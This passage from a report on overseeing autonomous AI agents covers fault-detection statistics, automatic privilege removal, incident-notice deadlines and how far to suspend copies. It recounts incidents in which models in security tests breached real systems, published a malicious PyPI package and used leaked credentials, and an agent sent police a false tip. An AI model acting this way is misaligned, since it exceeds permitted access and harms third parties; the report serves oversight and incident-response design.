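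Monitoring finds large faults much faster. In the joint trial, six of the day's 1,800 unreviewed payments were wrong. If staff check 50 of the 1,800 at random every day and a fault makes one payment in ten wrong, they will find at least two errors on 97 per cent of days, compared with about 1 per cent of days at the trial's error rate.

Small faults are much harder to detect. If the number of wrong payments doubles from six to 12 a day, the expected number of errors in a month's sample of 1,000 rises only from 3.3 to 6.7. With an alarm set at eight errors, the agency would have a false alarm in about 2 per cent of normal months but would detect the doubling in only 35 per cent of months. On average, it would take nearly three months to notice. A lower alarm would find the fault sooner but cause more false alarms.

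The agency can add other signals, such as a sudden fall in the number of flags, more refused requests or a new kind of payment. These may show within hours that something has changed, even if nobody yet knows whether the payments are wrong. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a commentary on US agencies, argues that an agent should lose some or all of its privileges if its behaviour changes materially. The benefits agency could set an automatic rule that removes the agent's permission to pay but lets it continue to prepare payments for people to release.

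The advantage of fixed expiry is that the agent loses its authority on a known date even if the agency loses interest in the deployment or a monitor breaks without anyone noticing. However, expiry interrupts good agents, while monitoring needs staff every day. An agent that moves money should have both expiry and monitoring. For an agent that only drafts letters, a yearly test and a rule about changes may be enough.

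### Late discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a partner's misconfiguration gave them access. According to Brinsa, Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation.

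Anthropic reversed this view on 9 September, after a deeper assessment and the discovery of a fourth incident. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside computers, apparently security companies' scanners, installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

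Anthropic wrote, "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us," and certifiers will often have less access to a model than its developer has. A good result before release is therefore a weak reason to let an agent keep its certificate after an incident.

The certifier should also be slow to accept an early explanation. Anthropic took 41 days to replace its first one. If developer B's agent had done something similar and the certifier had restored its certificate based on the first explanation, the agent would have resumed work while the main cause was still unknown. A simple check could have caught one of the causes beforehand. If an agent is certified on the assumption that it has no internet access, a program in the same environment can try to reach an outside address every morning and raise an alarm if it succeeds.

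Outsiders may not hear about an incident until long after it happens. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that 84 days passed after the breach before OpenAI told Australia about access to a Medicare portal. Parnes also reports that the false tip Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

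These delays may need different remedies. The 72 days were a failure of detection, and better monitoring could shorten them. The 84 days run from the breach, so they may include time before OpenAI knew about it as well as time when it knew but hadn't told Australia. Only a duty to notify can shorten the delay between knowing and telling. Developer B's agent would make about 120,000 look-ups in 84 days, or 60 working days. If the tax authority learned only then that the agent had been reading the wrong people's records, it could not have closed its database in time.

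### Who hears about a suspension, and when

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but notes that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them. "Super intelligence" is the term that US agencies now use for AI.

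The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused with hidden instructions. If developer B's agent read a stranger's tax record, that could be a control incident if the agent decided to do so by itself, but not if it was following instructions hidden in a forged letter. The stranger's privacy would suffer equally in both cases, so the four organisations in the benefits case should require notice of both. They should also report near-misses, such as the refused request for the partner's pay, in a regular summary.

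Under the practices described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target. They should also meet their legal duties to report, then voluntarily share further details with the government. Where appropriate, they should inform the public as early as feasible. This leaves much to the operator's judgement. A US Senate bill would be stricter, requiring large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

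Seventy-two hours is reasonable for a report to a regulator but much too slow for an organisation that could still prevent harm. The agency and its partners could agree on these deadlines, which are invented:

| Who | Deadline | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer and the payment system | Immediately, by an automatic alarm | Which payments to hold |
| The tax authority and both developers | 15 minutes after the stop | Which agent to refuse, and which credentials may be unsafe |
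| The certifier | One hour | The version, the known facts and who stopped the agent |
| Other users of the same version | The same day | Whether to stop their copies, and what to look for |
| Claimants who lost money or privacy | One working day after the agency identifies them | What happened and how to get help |
| Regulators | 72 hours, or sooner if the law requires it | The facts, the harm and the remedies so far |

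The deadlines start when a company has a reasonable suspicion, because waiting for proof could take weeks. The first notice should contain facts, such as times, versions and records, and leave out theories about the cause. The notice may turn out to be wrong, so the protection for people who stop an agent in good faith should also cover people who give notice.

Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures could unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, so the overseer's alarm has to be automatic. The agency also needs reports from outside, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents. A claimant who receives somebody else's letter may notice a leak before any monitor does, but someone has to read the complaint before the agency can act on it.

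### What happens to the other copies

A suspension is temporary, while a withdrawal ends the certificate. In either case the certifier has to decide how many copies to include. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the American practices include pausing similar agents, investigating whether they were involved and revoking any credentials the agent accessed. How far to go depends on the cause:

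| Likely cause | What to suspend |
|---|---|
| Somebody stole one copy's key | That copy, and every credential it could reach |
| The agent misreads a rule | Every copy of that version |
| A network setting is wrong | Every agent in that environment, whichever company made it |
| The base model has a dangerous tendency | Every agent with the same permission that uses the model, until a test clears it |

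The cause may be unknown in the first hour, so the safest default is to suspend every copy of the version. If nine other agencies of the same size use developer B's agent, this would affect 20,000 claims a day. Those agencies could let their copies keep preparing payments while staff release the urgent ones, which would limit delays for claimants who need the money that day. The certifier should decide when to narrow the suspension, because developer B has a commercial reason to describe any fault as local.

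Before the agents restart, the certifier needs evidence that the repair works. The American practices recommend rebuilding the system from verified copies, checking that the monitors and the stop control work, and replaying the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier should also test the repaired agent on new cases of the same kind. If developer B added a rule against looking up claimants' partners, for example, its agent would pass the replay but might still look up their parents.

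The repaired agent is a new version, so it needs a new entry on the certificate and new keys. Every relying party should refuse the old version from then on, because a forgotten copy could otherwise start running again with the fault that caused the suspension.
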